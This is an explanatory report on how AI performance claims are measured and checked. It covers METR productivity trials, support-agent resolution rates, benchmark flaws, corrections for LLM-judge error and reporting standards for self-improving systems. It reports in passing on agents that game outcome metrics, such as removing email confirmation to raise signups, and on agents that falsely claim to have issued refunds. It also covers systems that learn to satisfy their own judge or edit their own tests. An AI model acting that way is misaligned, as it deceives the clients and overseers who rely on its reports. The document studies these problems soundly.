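People are also unreliable judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterward that AI had made them about 20% faster.

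A developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it, so any estimate of the time saved depends on a guess. Random assignment made it possible to compare actual times with and without AI.

The slowdown no longer holds. METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but announced in February 2026 that the results were unreliable. AI had become so useful that many developers refused to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less helpful than it is.

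In the raw data, tasks took 18% less time for developers who had also been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was asked. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an attractive dashboard that the project didn't need.

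Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. This is a reason to doubt their memories, although they were not the people in the trial, and value is not the same as speed. METR examined the seven people who gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. It could see the public output of two of them and concluded that both were overstating the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

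### What counts as a resolved request

Companies that sell customer-service agents often advertise a resolution rate, the share of conversations that the agent resolves without human help. This is a claim about performance in actual use, so the second gap should not arise. The first gap still does, because somebody has to decide what counts as resolved.

As of 2025, Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer said the answer was satisfactory, or left after the agent's last answer without asking for more help. It charged clients $0.99 for each resolution. Its competitor Zendesk waited until a conversation had been inactive for 72 hours, then had a language model decide whether the agent had resolved the request. Intercom therefore judged its agent with a rule it had written, while Zendesk used a model it ran itself.

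A customer who leaves without replying may have been helped or may have given up. Suppose that out of 1,000 customers, 250 confirm that the answer helped, 400 leave without replying and 350 ask for a person. Intercom's rule counts the first two groups as resolved, which gives a resolution rate of 65%. If a quarter of the silent customers gave up, the agent helped only 55%. If the company then makes it harder to find the option to reach a person, and 100 of the 350 leave silently instead, the resolution rate rises to 75% even though the agent has helped no more customers than before.

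False reports of success can also keep customers from complaining. A customer who believes an agent's claim to have issued a refund will leave satisfied, and might discover the problem only when the money doesn't arrive. A model judge that reads the conversation afterward may also miss the false claim, as Advani's tests showed.

A company that buys such an agent can measure more than the vendor does. It can check its own records for the refund, or check whether the same customer came back by phone or email with the same problem within two weeks. It has good reason to check because it pays per resolution. Readers of the vendor's advertisement cannot see those records, and there are few independent public measurements of resolution rates.

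### AI companies measuring their own progress

AI developers increasingly make claims about how their own research is going, especially whether AI is speeding it up. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind had found its AI progress was not accelerating significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index, a combined measure of its models' abilities, had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment.

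This claim is less flattering than those companies usually make about their products, which makes it more credible. But a company might also prefer to report slow progress if faster progress would call for stricter safety measures, and nobody outside the company can recalculate an internal index. A steady rise also doesn't show whether AI is helping, because progress might have slowed without it. DeepMind can't observe its progress without AI, just as a developer who used AI for a task can't observe the same task done by hand.

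*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported on November 29 that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He meant AI helping scientists build its successors. AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster than before, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but the public can't check either one.

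Anthropic let METR, an outside organization, spend 11 weeks examining its internal data and interviewing staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

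METR found substantial acceleration, which its team had not expected, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had also been willing to criticize Anthropic, concluding in May that a staff survey in one of the company's risk reports provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

Readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that it had depended on redacted material, so readers at least know how much they are missing. Much of the evidence also concerned tasks with clear answers, so the second gap remains, and Anthropic's models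 may be improving more slowly on open-ended work.

### When the outside measure is wrong

Results from real use are slow, noisy and hard to interpret, which is a fair argument for internal judges. When METR published its study of maintainers, the newest model in it was about six months old. An internal judge scores the builder's current version within minutes.

Field results also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose a customer-service agent resolves 80% of delivery questions and 30% of billing disputes. If its requests are split evenly between the two, it resolves 55% overall. If the holiday season raises the share of delivery questions to 80%, it resolves 70% without having improved. A builder can correct for this by comparing results within each type of request or by assigning customers to the old and new versions at random. Some changes are harder to correct for. METR points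 out that maintainers may change their standards as agents write more of the code they review, in which case an approval rate from 2026 would not be comparable to one from 2028.

Outcome measures can reward the wrong thing as well, as happened when an agent raised Park and Choi's signup count by removing email confirmation.

Public benchmarks are faster and easier to compare, but they also contain errors. OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified had design flaws and that its contents had leaked into models' training data, so it recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

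The flaws distort scores in both directions. Some tests require details missing from the instructions, so they reject code that works. Others check too little and accept incomplete code. Leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of the 80.3% score, so at least 10 points came from broken ones. Much of the rise is surely real, since broken tasks could account for at most 30 of the 57 points gained. But at scores this high, differences of a few points between models may reflect the faulty tests more than the models' abilities.

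Faults like these are common. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Epoch AI, in its latest benchmark reviews, had rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to rate four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

An internal judge can help find such faults. OpenAI first used an automated filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks, then had agents built on its own coding system, Codex, inspect the tests and run the code. A researcher made the final judgment, and this review found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the benchmark when its models fail, so a verdict from its agents alone would deserve some suspicion. But five experienced software engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and they found 249 broken.

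## Correcting a judge's scores with outside labels

Experts can rarely label every output that a judge scores, but a builder can often afford a few hundred labels. These labels show how often the judge is wrong, so the builder can adjust the judge's score to estimate the system's true performance.

### The correction formula

The earlier formula gives a judge's pass rate, s, from the share of good outputs, q, and the judge's true- and false-positive rates, t and f:

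s = qt + (1 − q)f

Moving f to the left gives s − f = q(t − f), and dividing by t − f gives the true share of good outputs:

q = (s − f) / (t − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how many people have a disease from a medical test that makes mistakes. It requires a judge that is more likely to accept a good output than a bad one.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good outputs, and its pass rate rises from 80% to 88% after a round of optimization. The meaning of that rise depends on the judge's false-positive rate.

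| | Pass rate | False-positive rate | Calculation | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 80% | 0.40 | (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) | 80% |
| After, same false-positive rate | 88% | 0.40 | (0.88 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) | 96% |
| After, higher false-positive rate | 88% | 0.80 | (0.88 − 0.80) / (0.90 − 0.80) | 80% |

If the false-positive rate stayed the same, the system improved by 16 points, twice as much as its score did. If the rate doubled because the system's bad outputs became more convincing, the system did not improve.

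A builder who has only the old labels would calculate 96% in both cases. If the true figure is 80%, that estimate is further off than the uncorrected 88%. The error would have been much larger in Zhou's experiment with a model that trained on its own verdicts. Correcting the final pass rate with the old error rates would have put accuracy close to 90%, when it was about 20%.

The builder therefore has to collect labels on outputs produced after optimization. Even a small sample can be enough to detect a large change. Among 100 new outputs, experts would find about 4 bad ones if true performance had risen to 96%, and about 20 if it had stayed at 80%.

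### Labels from one system applied to another

Borrowed labels cause the same problem when a builder compares two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark exam answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, the difference t − f was 0.53 for Qwen's answers and 0.18 for Gemma's when Gemma 4 31B was the judge, and 0.38 and 0.09 when Mistral Large was the judge. Mistral Large is unrelated to either model and showed a similar gap, so the family connection between Gemma 4 and Gemma 3 probably explains little of it.

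When Fiedler used one model's error rates to correct both models' scores, one comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence. The corrections worked better on math questions, where the two models' error rates were more similar. A builder can check whether two systems are similar enough to share error rates, but the check requires labels for both, which removes much of the saving in labeling.

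Measuring a judge's error rates separately for different kinds of output can help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds this approach into its estimates. For example, a judge might accept 20% of bad short replies and 60% of bad long ones. If the share of bad replies that are long rises from half to 90%, the overall false-positive rate rises from 40% to 56%, even though the rates for short and long replies stay the same. Separate rates help only if the builder has identified the property that misleads the judge.

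The judge may also change. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) warns that models accessed through a provider's servers can drift as the provider updates them, sometimes without notice. This is easier to fix, because the experts' labels remain valid and the builder only has to rerun the judge on the labeled outputs.

### Margins of error

The judge's error rates come from a limited number of labels, so they are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend publishing the corrected estimate with a confidence interval that takes this into account. If the judge scores n outputs, and experts label m₁ good outputs and m₀ bad ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

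[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − q)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + q²t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

Running the judge on more outputs reduces only the part of the uncertainty that contains n, and reducing the rest requires more labels. A weak judge magnifies every error because the correction divides by t − f, which is small for such a judge. In the worked example, doubling the false-positive rate lowers t − f from 0.5 to 0.1, so an error of one point in the judge's pass rate shifts the corrected estimate by 10 points instead of 2.

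Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepts 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones. Its raw score is too high when true performance is below 75% and too low when it is above. The corrected confidence interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an ordinary interval around the raw score almost never did, except when true performance was near a few values. The corrected intervals were also reliable on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, but at 18 to 27 points wide, they could not confirm a gain of a few points.

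A builder with 200 labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of those outputs that experts considered good. Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction formula gives a more precise estimate than this. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, its accuracy has to be above about 85% when about half the outputs are good, and higher otherwise. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

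### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula can do worse than the labels alone because it uses them only to measure the judge's error rates. It ignores what they show directly about the share of good outputs. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses that information as well. In its simplest form,

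estimate = judge's average score on unlabeled outputs + average of (expert label − judge's score) on labeled outputs

Suppose a judge accepts 88% of 10,000 outputs, and experts label another 200 chosen at random. The judge accepts 180 of those 200 (90%), and the experts accept 164 (82%). The judge was too generous by 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 88 − 8 = 80%. The expert labels alone would give 82%, but the judge's higher pass rate on the labeled outputs suggests that they were slightly better than usual.

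If the labeled outputs are a random sample of the ones being evaluated, the estimate is right on average however biased the judge is. A poor judge can still add noise. The usual remedy is to multiply each of the judge's scores by a weight, w:

estimate = w × (judge's average on unlabeled outputs) + average of (expert label − w × judge's score) on labeled outputs

Giving the judge's scores a weight of zero removes them from the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and that a well-chosen weight makes the estimate at least as precise as one based on the labels alone.

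The table shows each method's approximate 95% margin of error in the worked example, calculated from the published variance formulas. It assumes true performance of 80%, 200 random labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

| Method | False-positive rate 0.40 | False-positive rate 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Correction formula | ±9.6 points | ±45 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | ±5.5 points | ±6.7 points |
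| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±4.8 points | ±5.5 points |

With the better judge, the best method narrows the margin by less than a point. With the worse one, the judge adds almost nothing.

The correction formula has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the labeled set contains a different share of good outputs from the set being evaluated, which can happen if a builder deliberately labels many failures to study them. Lee and colleagues simulated labeled sets in which between 25% and 75% of outputs were good, while the evaluated set stayed at 50%. Prediction-powered inference did not stay accurate, but the correction formula did, because it requires only that the judge's error rates be the same in both sets.

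Neither method works with labels from before optimization. In the worked example, the judge's pass rate and true performance were both 80% before optimization, so prediction-powered inference would make no adjustment and report the judge's later pass rate of 88%.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such method can achieve. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, n labels can be worth at most

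n / (1 − ρ²)

labels used on their own. Dorner and colleagues then show that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no better at judging than the graded model is at its task. In that case, the judge can save at most half of the labels.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge makes 100 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 100 wrong answers and also 100 right ones. Then ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct labels, is about 0.44, and 100 labels combined with the judge's scores estimate the model's accuracy as precisely as 180 labels alone. If the judge's 100 mistakes are instead accepting every wrong answer, it accepts all 1,000 answers and doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

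The limit depends on several assumptions:

- Labels and verdicts are both yes or no.
- Experts label a random sample of the outputs.
- The method is unbiased and does not model how hard each task is.
- The model is right at least half the time, and at least as often as the judge agrees with the true labels.

By symmetry, the limit also applies to a system that usually fails, if the judge agrees with experts no more often than it would by rejecting everything.

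In experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, using a judge could reduce the number of outside labels needed by less than half, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, but Dorner and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to such judges when prediction-powered inference is used.

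The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each label can be worth up to four. For example, the agent judge that Zhuge and colleagues tested could open the files it was judging. It agreed with experts on 90% of OpenHands's requirements and accepted almost the same number overall. If the requirements were independent, those figures would make each expert label worth nearly three, so the builder would still need about a third of the labels.

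### High agreement with little information

A judge's rate of agreement with experts, which builders often cite in its defense, can be high even if its verdicts are random. If 95% of a system's outputs are good, a judge that accepts a random 95% of them will agree with the experts about 90% of the time, and its average score will be right. But its verdicts contain no information about which outputs are good, and it would keep accepting 95% if the system got worse.

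Agreement also puts only a loose limit on bias. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 95% agreement can overrate one system by 5 points and underrate another by 5. Without further assumptions, its scores can therefore rank two systems in the wrong order if their true performance differs by less than 10 points. To compare systems 2 points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each.

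A judge weaker than the models it grades can reverse their ranking. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and then grades other models using its own answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 plus 15 more. The key is wrong on the other 20 questions, so the judge marks the extra right answers as errors and the models' mistakes as correct. It therefore gives A 95% and B 85%, when their true scores are 85% and 95%.

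### TASTE and judges near chance

Some judges do barely better than guessing on the work that builders most want them to assess. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred, using 92 pairs of proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost every other model scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of agents.

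When a judge is right only about 60% of the time, a small error in its estimated accuracy can greatly change the corrected result. Suppose researchers would prefer a new version's proposals to the old version's in 70% of comparisons. A judge that is right 60% of the time will prefer them in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of comparisons. The correction formula turns this back into 70%, but only if the judge's accuracy is 60%. Each model's accuracy on TASTE is uncertain by about 10 points either way. If the judge's true accuracy is 70%, the same 54% means researchers would prefer the new version in 60% of comparisons. If it is 55%, the corrected figure is 90%, and at 50% the formula divides by zero.

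Such a judge saves almost no labels either. When each option is better half the time, an accuracy of 60% gives a ρ² of 0.04, so 100 labels with the judge yield about the same precision as 104 without it.

The models did poorly partly because they used a different standard from the researchers. Both read a rubric with instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models often judged proposals on that anyway. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs drawn from different prompts, which implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs written for the same prompt. Removing the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. The sample is small, but the result suggests that better instructions could help.

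### When the experts disagree

The researchers' preferences were an unreliable reference. Ten researchers took part, and four of them scored each of 135 proposals from 1 to 5. At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time. If each pair had a right answer and the researchers made independent mistakes at the same rate, each was right about 62% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match a single researcher's choice only about 62% of the time.

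The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49% afterward. Agreement was higher, at 68%, for revised judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues arrived at 77% by keeping only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. A narrower check using only researchers who had scored both proposals gave 83% on 50 of the 92 pairs.

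This filtering made the labels more reliable but removed most of the close calls. The gap between 77% and 60% is evidence that models miss differences experts find clear. It doesn't show that experts would beat models on the close calls, where they barely agreed with each other.

Some of the disagreement came from mistakes that more time or clearer writing could fix. In 17% of cases a researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had only about 10 minutes per proposal, which the published schedule supports. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about how techniques or future AIs would behave, and 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. More labels can't settle a disagreement over what makes a proposal good, so the builder has to specify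 whose standard the claim refers to.

Errors in the labels also carry over into every correction. Suppose 80% of outputs are good, but experts mislabel a random 10% of them all. They will call 74% good, and with enough labels both the correction formula and prediction-powered inference will converge to 74%. The judge will also look worse than it is. If it accepts 90% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones, its measured false-positive rate will be about 55%, because many of the outputs that experts labeled bad are good. Labels from another model can have the same problem, and a model supplied most of the labels in Wahi's codebase benchmark.

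Experts can agree and still be wrong. Agreement between raters shows that their ratings are reliable, but the ratings are valid only if they measure what the claim is about. Two experts who read only an agent's report of a refund might agree perfectly and both miss that the money never arrived. In TASTE, nobody carried out the proposed research, so its labels record what ten researchers from two organizations preferred, which may differ from what would have worked.

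When a task produces measurable results, researchers can test judgment without relying on preferences. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each chose experiments for a fixed coding agent to run, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing power, a 2.3-fold advantage (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

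The two results don't contradict each other, because TasteVal tests the design of experiments for a given problem, while TASTE evaluates which proposals are worth pursuing. But a model with good judgment about experiments might score poorly on a test of agreement with experts, particularly where the experts are wrong.

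## What a claim of improvement should report

Researchers who build self-improving AI systems usually test the final system, but few check whether their method would work a second time. Chen and colleagues found this in a census of papers that had appeared on the preprint server arXiv by October 17, 2026. They searched for recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI system's improvements help it make further ones. The search returned 173 papers, 106 of which had appeared since the start of September. They identified 90 studies that ran such a loop and described it as recursive self-improvement.

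### Current practice

By a generous standard, 81 of the 90 studies (90%) evaluated their system on something beyond its development tasks. Of those 81, 14 also used the evaluation tasks to choose between versions, 5 kept only part of the headline result separate from development, and 8 did not explain how the tasks related to development. The other 54 (60% of the 90) reported results on tasks that played no part in selection. Only 20 studies (22%) audited at least two runs of the whole loop.

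In 34 studies (38%), the development signal included the system's own judgment or another model's. In 14, the system could change its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of these reported no fixed outside reference for those changes.

The true share of studies with properly separated tasks, meaning tasks not used for selection, is probably below 60%, because an AI assistant did much of the coding and coded too generously. A person who had not seen the assistant's answers coded a random sample of 30 papers and disagreed with it on 177 of 900 items. A third reader settled each dispute without knowing whose answer was whose, and overruled the assistant in 174 of them. The assistant had coded 66% of the sampled studies as having separate tasks, but the share was 41% after the disputes were settled.

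By the settled codes, 45% of the 22 sampled studies that described their own loops as recursive self-improvement reported results on unused tasks, and 14% reported audited repeat runs. With so few studies, the 45% is compatible with a true share from about 27% to 65%. Chen and colleagues then tightened their coding rules, but no person checked most of the codes outside the sample. The third reader reviewed only disputed codes, so any mistake shared by the assistant and the human coder remains in the data.

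### Matching the evidence to the claim

Chen and colleagues propose a reporting standard in which the evidence required depends on what a study claims. The last column shows how many studies reported the main part of that evidence.

| Claim | Evidence required | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | An audit of the original and final systems on tasks unused for selection, with an independent grader | 54 of 90 |
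| Gains accumulate | Audited scores on the same tasks at rounds chosen in advance | 27 of the 45 that made the claim |
| The loop works repeatedly | Two or more full runs from the same start, all audited, with the spread of results | 20 of 90 |
| The improvement procedure got better | Old and new procedures applied to the same starting system on equal budgets, with the results audited | 4 of the 26 that made the claim |
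| Gains in the procedure are growing | The same comparison repeated over time, with total cost | Not measured |

The 54 studies in the top row used separate tasks, but some of their graders may still have made the same errors as the development judge. A team that claims only that its final system is better does not need to repeat its loop or test its improvement procedure.

A claim that gains accumulate needs audits along the way. ECG-RSI, for example, is a system that revises how it produces training data. Over three rounds, its error rate on the examples that guided development fell from 39.6% to 21.3%. Its successive gains on seven outside benchmarks were 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points, and scores on three of the benchmarks fell in the last round. With only a final audit, readers would have seen a large total gain but not that progress had nearly stopped.

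A claim of improvement should report results from several runs of the improvement loop, because repeated tests of one finished system measure only the variation in that system's answers. MedForge-RSI, which registered its configurations in advance, found that the best result from a single run often failed to recur in others. Two successful runs are also weak evidence of reliability, since a loop that helps only half the time will succeed in both runs a quarter of the time.

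Builders who claim that the loop itself caused an improvement should compare it with another use of the same resources, such as sampling more answers from the original system. Only 37% of the studies matched the budget in such a comparison. Builders should also report how many versions they tried and how often people repaired the system along the way. The number of versions matters because a long search can appear to show progress even when every change is useless.

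Ren and colleagues recommend two changes for the final report, a different judge and a different rubric. Changing the judge is safer, because a model that misunderstands a task may still misunderstand it with new criteria. Chen and colleagues ask for more information about any model that grades an audit. Builders should state how that model relates to the agent and the development judge, and how often it agrees with expert labels or executable checks on outputs produced after optimization. If a panel includes the system's own judge, they should report the result with and without its votes.

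### Why the starting point has to be the same

Suppose a system that rewrites its own improvement procedure gains 1 point in an early round and 8 in a later one. The new procedure may be better, or the system may have since acquired a tool that makes further progress easy, in which case the old procedure might also have gained 8 points.

Let g(S, P) be the expected gain when procedure P works on system S with a fixed budget. If S₁ and P₁ are the early system and procedure, and S₂ and P₂ the later ones, the observed difference in gains is

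g(S₂, P₂) − g(S₁, P₁) = [g(S₂, P₂) − g(S₂, P₁)] + [g(S₂, P₁) − g(S₁, P₁)]

The first bracketed term is due to the better procedure, and the rest is due to the different starting point. An ordinary run never applies the old procedure to the later system, so it gives no value for g(S₂, P₁), and the two effects can't be separated however long the run is observed.

When two improvement procedures are compared, the starting systems have to be identical in everything except the procedure. Matching their starting scores is not enough. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two systems both score zero, but any procedure would add 10 points to one and 80 to the other. Running the old procedure on the first system and the new one on the second would make the new procedure look 70 points better, although the two procedures are equally good.

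The MetaRSI developers made two copies of one released system and improved one with the original procedure and the other with the updated procedure, using the same budget and sealed test data. The original procedure added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. Srikanth and colleagues ran a similar test with AIDE², the loop that rewrites a research agent. An agent that the loop had discovered and an agent designed by people each drove the loop three times from the same start. Their average scores were 0.780 and 0.782 respectively, and the researchers reported the result as inconclusive.

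Most studies that claimed a better procedure ran a related comparison, and nearly all of those comparisons favored the new method. Seven studies compared a loop that could change its procedure with one that could not. This tests whether allowing changes improves results over a whole run. But the two loops are soon working on different systems, so the comparison can't show that the later procedure is better than the earlier one.

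### "Our support agent now resolves 85% of requests"

In 2025 MLCommons (2025), an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, asked experts what evaluations they would need before launching an agent that can place orders or issue refunds. A company that buys such an agent has a similar question. Suppose a vendor advertises, "Our support agent now resolves 85% of requests." This is a claim about performance in actual use, and the word "now" also implies that the agent has improved. To make it checkable, the vendor should disclose:

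1. **Which requests it counted.** If an agent passes 200 of 1,000 requests straight to a person and resolves 680 of the other 800, it has resolved 85% of the requests it attempted but 68% of all requests. The client's logs can settle this.
2. **What counts as resolved.** The client's records of refunds and repeat complaints are better evidence than a customer's silence.
3. **Who or what made the decision.** If it was a model judge, the vendor should name the model and say whether the same judge guided development. Experts who don't work for the vendor should label a random sample of the current version's conversations, with access to the client's records, so that the judge's score can be corrected.
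4. **What the comparison is.** The old and new versions should receive requests at random during the same period. Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% takes about 900 requests per version, which a large support center may handle in a day.
5. **How the vendor chose the version.** Only the vendor knows how many versions it tried and whether it picked the winner using the same data that it reports. An outside evaluator would need the development logs to confirm its answer.
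6. **Where the result applies.** The vendor should give the dates, the types of request, the languages and the number of clients, and explain how it chose those clients.

A better-supported claim might read: "In September, three clients randomly assigned 6,000 delivery and billing requests to our current agent or the June version. The current agent resolved 85% without human help, and the June version resolved 81%. A request counted as resolved if the client's records confirmed the outcome and the customer did not return with the same problem within 14 days." The margin of error on the 4-point gain would be about 2 points. Readers would still need to know whether the vendor had chosen its three most satisfied clients.

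This result would support a claim that the September agent was better than the June one for those clients. The vendor would need audited results for each month to claim that its agent "gets better every month", and the same-start comparison to claim that the agent is learning how to improve itself.

### Grades of evidence

An 85% result can rest on weak or strong evidence. The grades below are ordered from weakest to strongest for a typical claim about use.

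| Evidence for the 85% | What it improves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own score, or its development judge's | Speed and cost | The agent may have learned to satisfy the judge |
| A separate judge on unused tasks | Reduces the effect of selection and some self-preference | The two judges may share errors |
| An audit with expert labels on current outputs | Measures the judge's errors | The vendor chooses the tasks and may withhold bad results |
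| An outside evaluator with its own tasks and labels | Removes the vendor's control over the test | Test requests may differ from real ones |
| Outcomes in real use, with random assignment | Measures the result that clients pay for | The outcome may be badly defined, or hold only for a few clients |

The order can change with the claim and the quality of the work. An outside evaluator who reruns the vendor's judge on the vendor's transcripts can confirm the arithmetic but will also reproduce the judge's mistakes. An in-house audit with expert labels would be more informative. Field results without a comparison group can mislead if the mix of requests changes. If the claim is only that a program returns the right number, a well-written test may be better evidence than a panel of experts.

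### Rules with legal force

In the United States, the most relevant rule for the 85% claim appears in a 1984 policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive advertising. Advertisers must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. If an advertisement implies a certain level of proof, for example with the words "tests show", the advertiser must have at least that much. Otherwise, what is reasonable depends on factors including the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. Voluntary evaluation standards could therefore influence how much evidence the law requires.

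The commission applied this approach in 2025 to Workado, an AI company that had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the commission's complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and the underlying model had been trained only to classify academic writing. Workado agreed to an order that bars it from making claims about effectiveness without reliable evidence. The rule does not specifically require unused test tasks or an outside evaluator, and advertisers don't have to file their evidence in advance.

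The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories commit to having independent outside evaluators test their models as well, with exceptions, such as when they search for qualified evaluators and find none. According to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), the code also requires evidence that evaluations are reproducible and that their results carry over to real-world conditions (external validity). The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on what should count as a qualified, independent evaluator, and published the workshop report as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

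The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate models itself. The advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that specify what access this includes, such as the model's weights and every level of access that the developer's employees have. These powers and duties concern large-scale risks, and they do not require a company that builds a support agent on someone else's model to prove the agent's resolution rate.

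More legal requirements may follow. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

### Voluntary standards

Most of the detailed guidance on evaluation is voluntary. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated benchmarks that covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes these practices as preliminary.

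In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, published more specific guidance that builds on the draft. The network recommends checking a model judge against human judgments on a representative sample, keeping the judge's logs and reporting uncertainty. It also recommends using separate items for tuning and for the final result, and lists failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes.

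As a rule of thumb, the guidance suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final result. If 25 of 100 items are kept, an 85% score has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so a builder with few tasks needs to keep a larger share or make a more modest claim. The guidance formally excludes evaluations of agents but says that many of its practices apply to them.

In a pilot, NIST (2025) compared prepared prompts, deliberate attacks and field testing, in which people use an application in realistic settings. On a scale where 10 is the highest risk, an application for discussing TV shows without spoilers scored 2.3 with prepared prompts and 4.3 in field testing, while a meal planner scored 6.3 and 2.8. These are example results from single applications, but they show that prepared prompts can understate or overstate risk. The field testers followed assigned scenarios, so even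 their results would not establish how an agent performs with real customers.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft method for designing assessments of real-world impact, which organizations can use as they see fit. NIST also offers voluntary tests on data that developers can't see, starting with image analysis.

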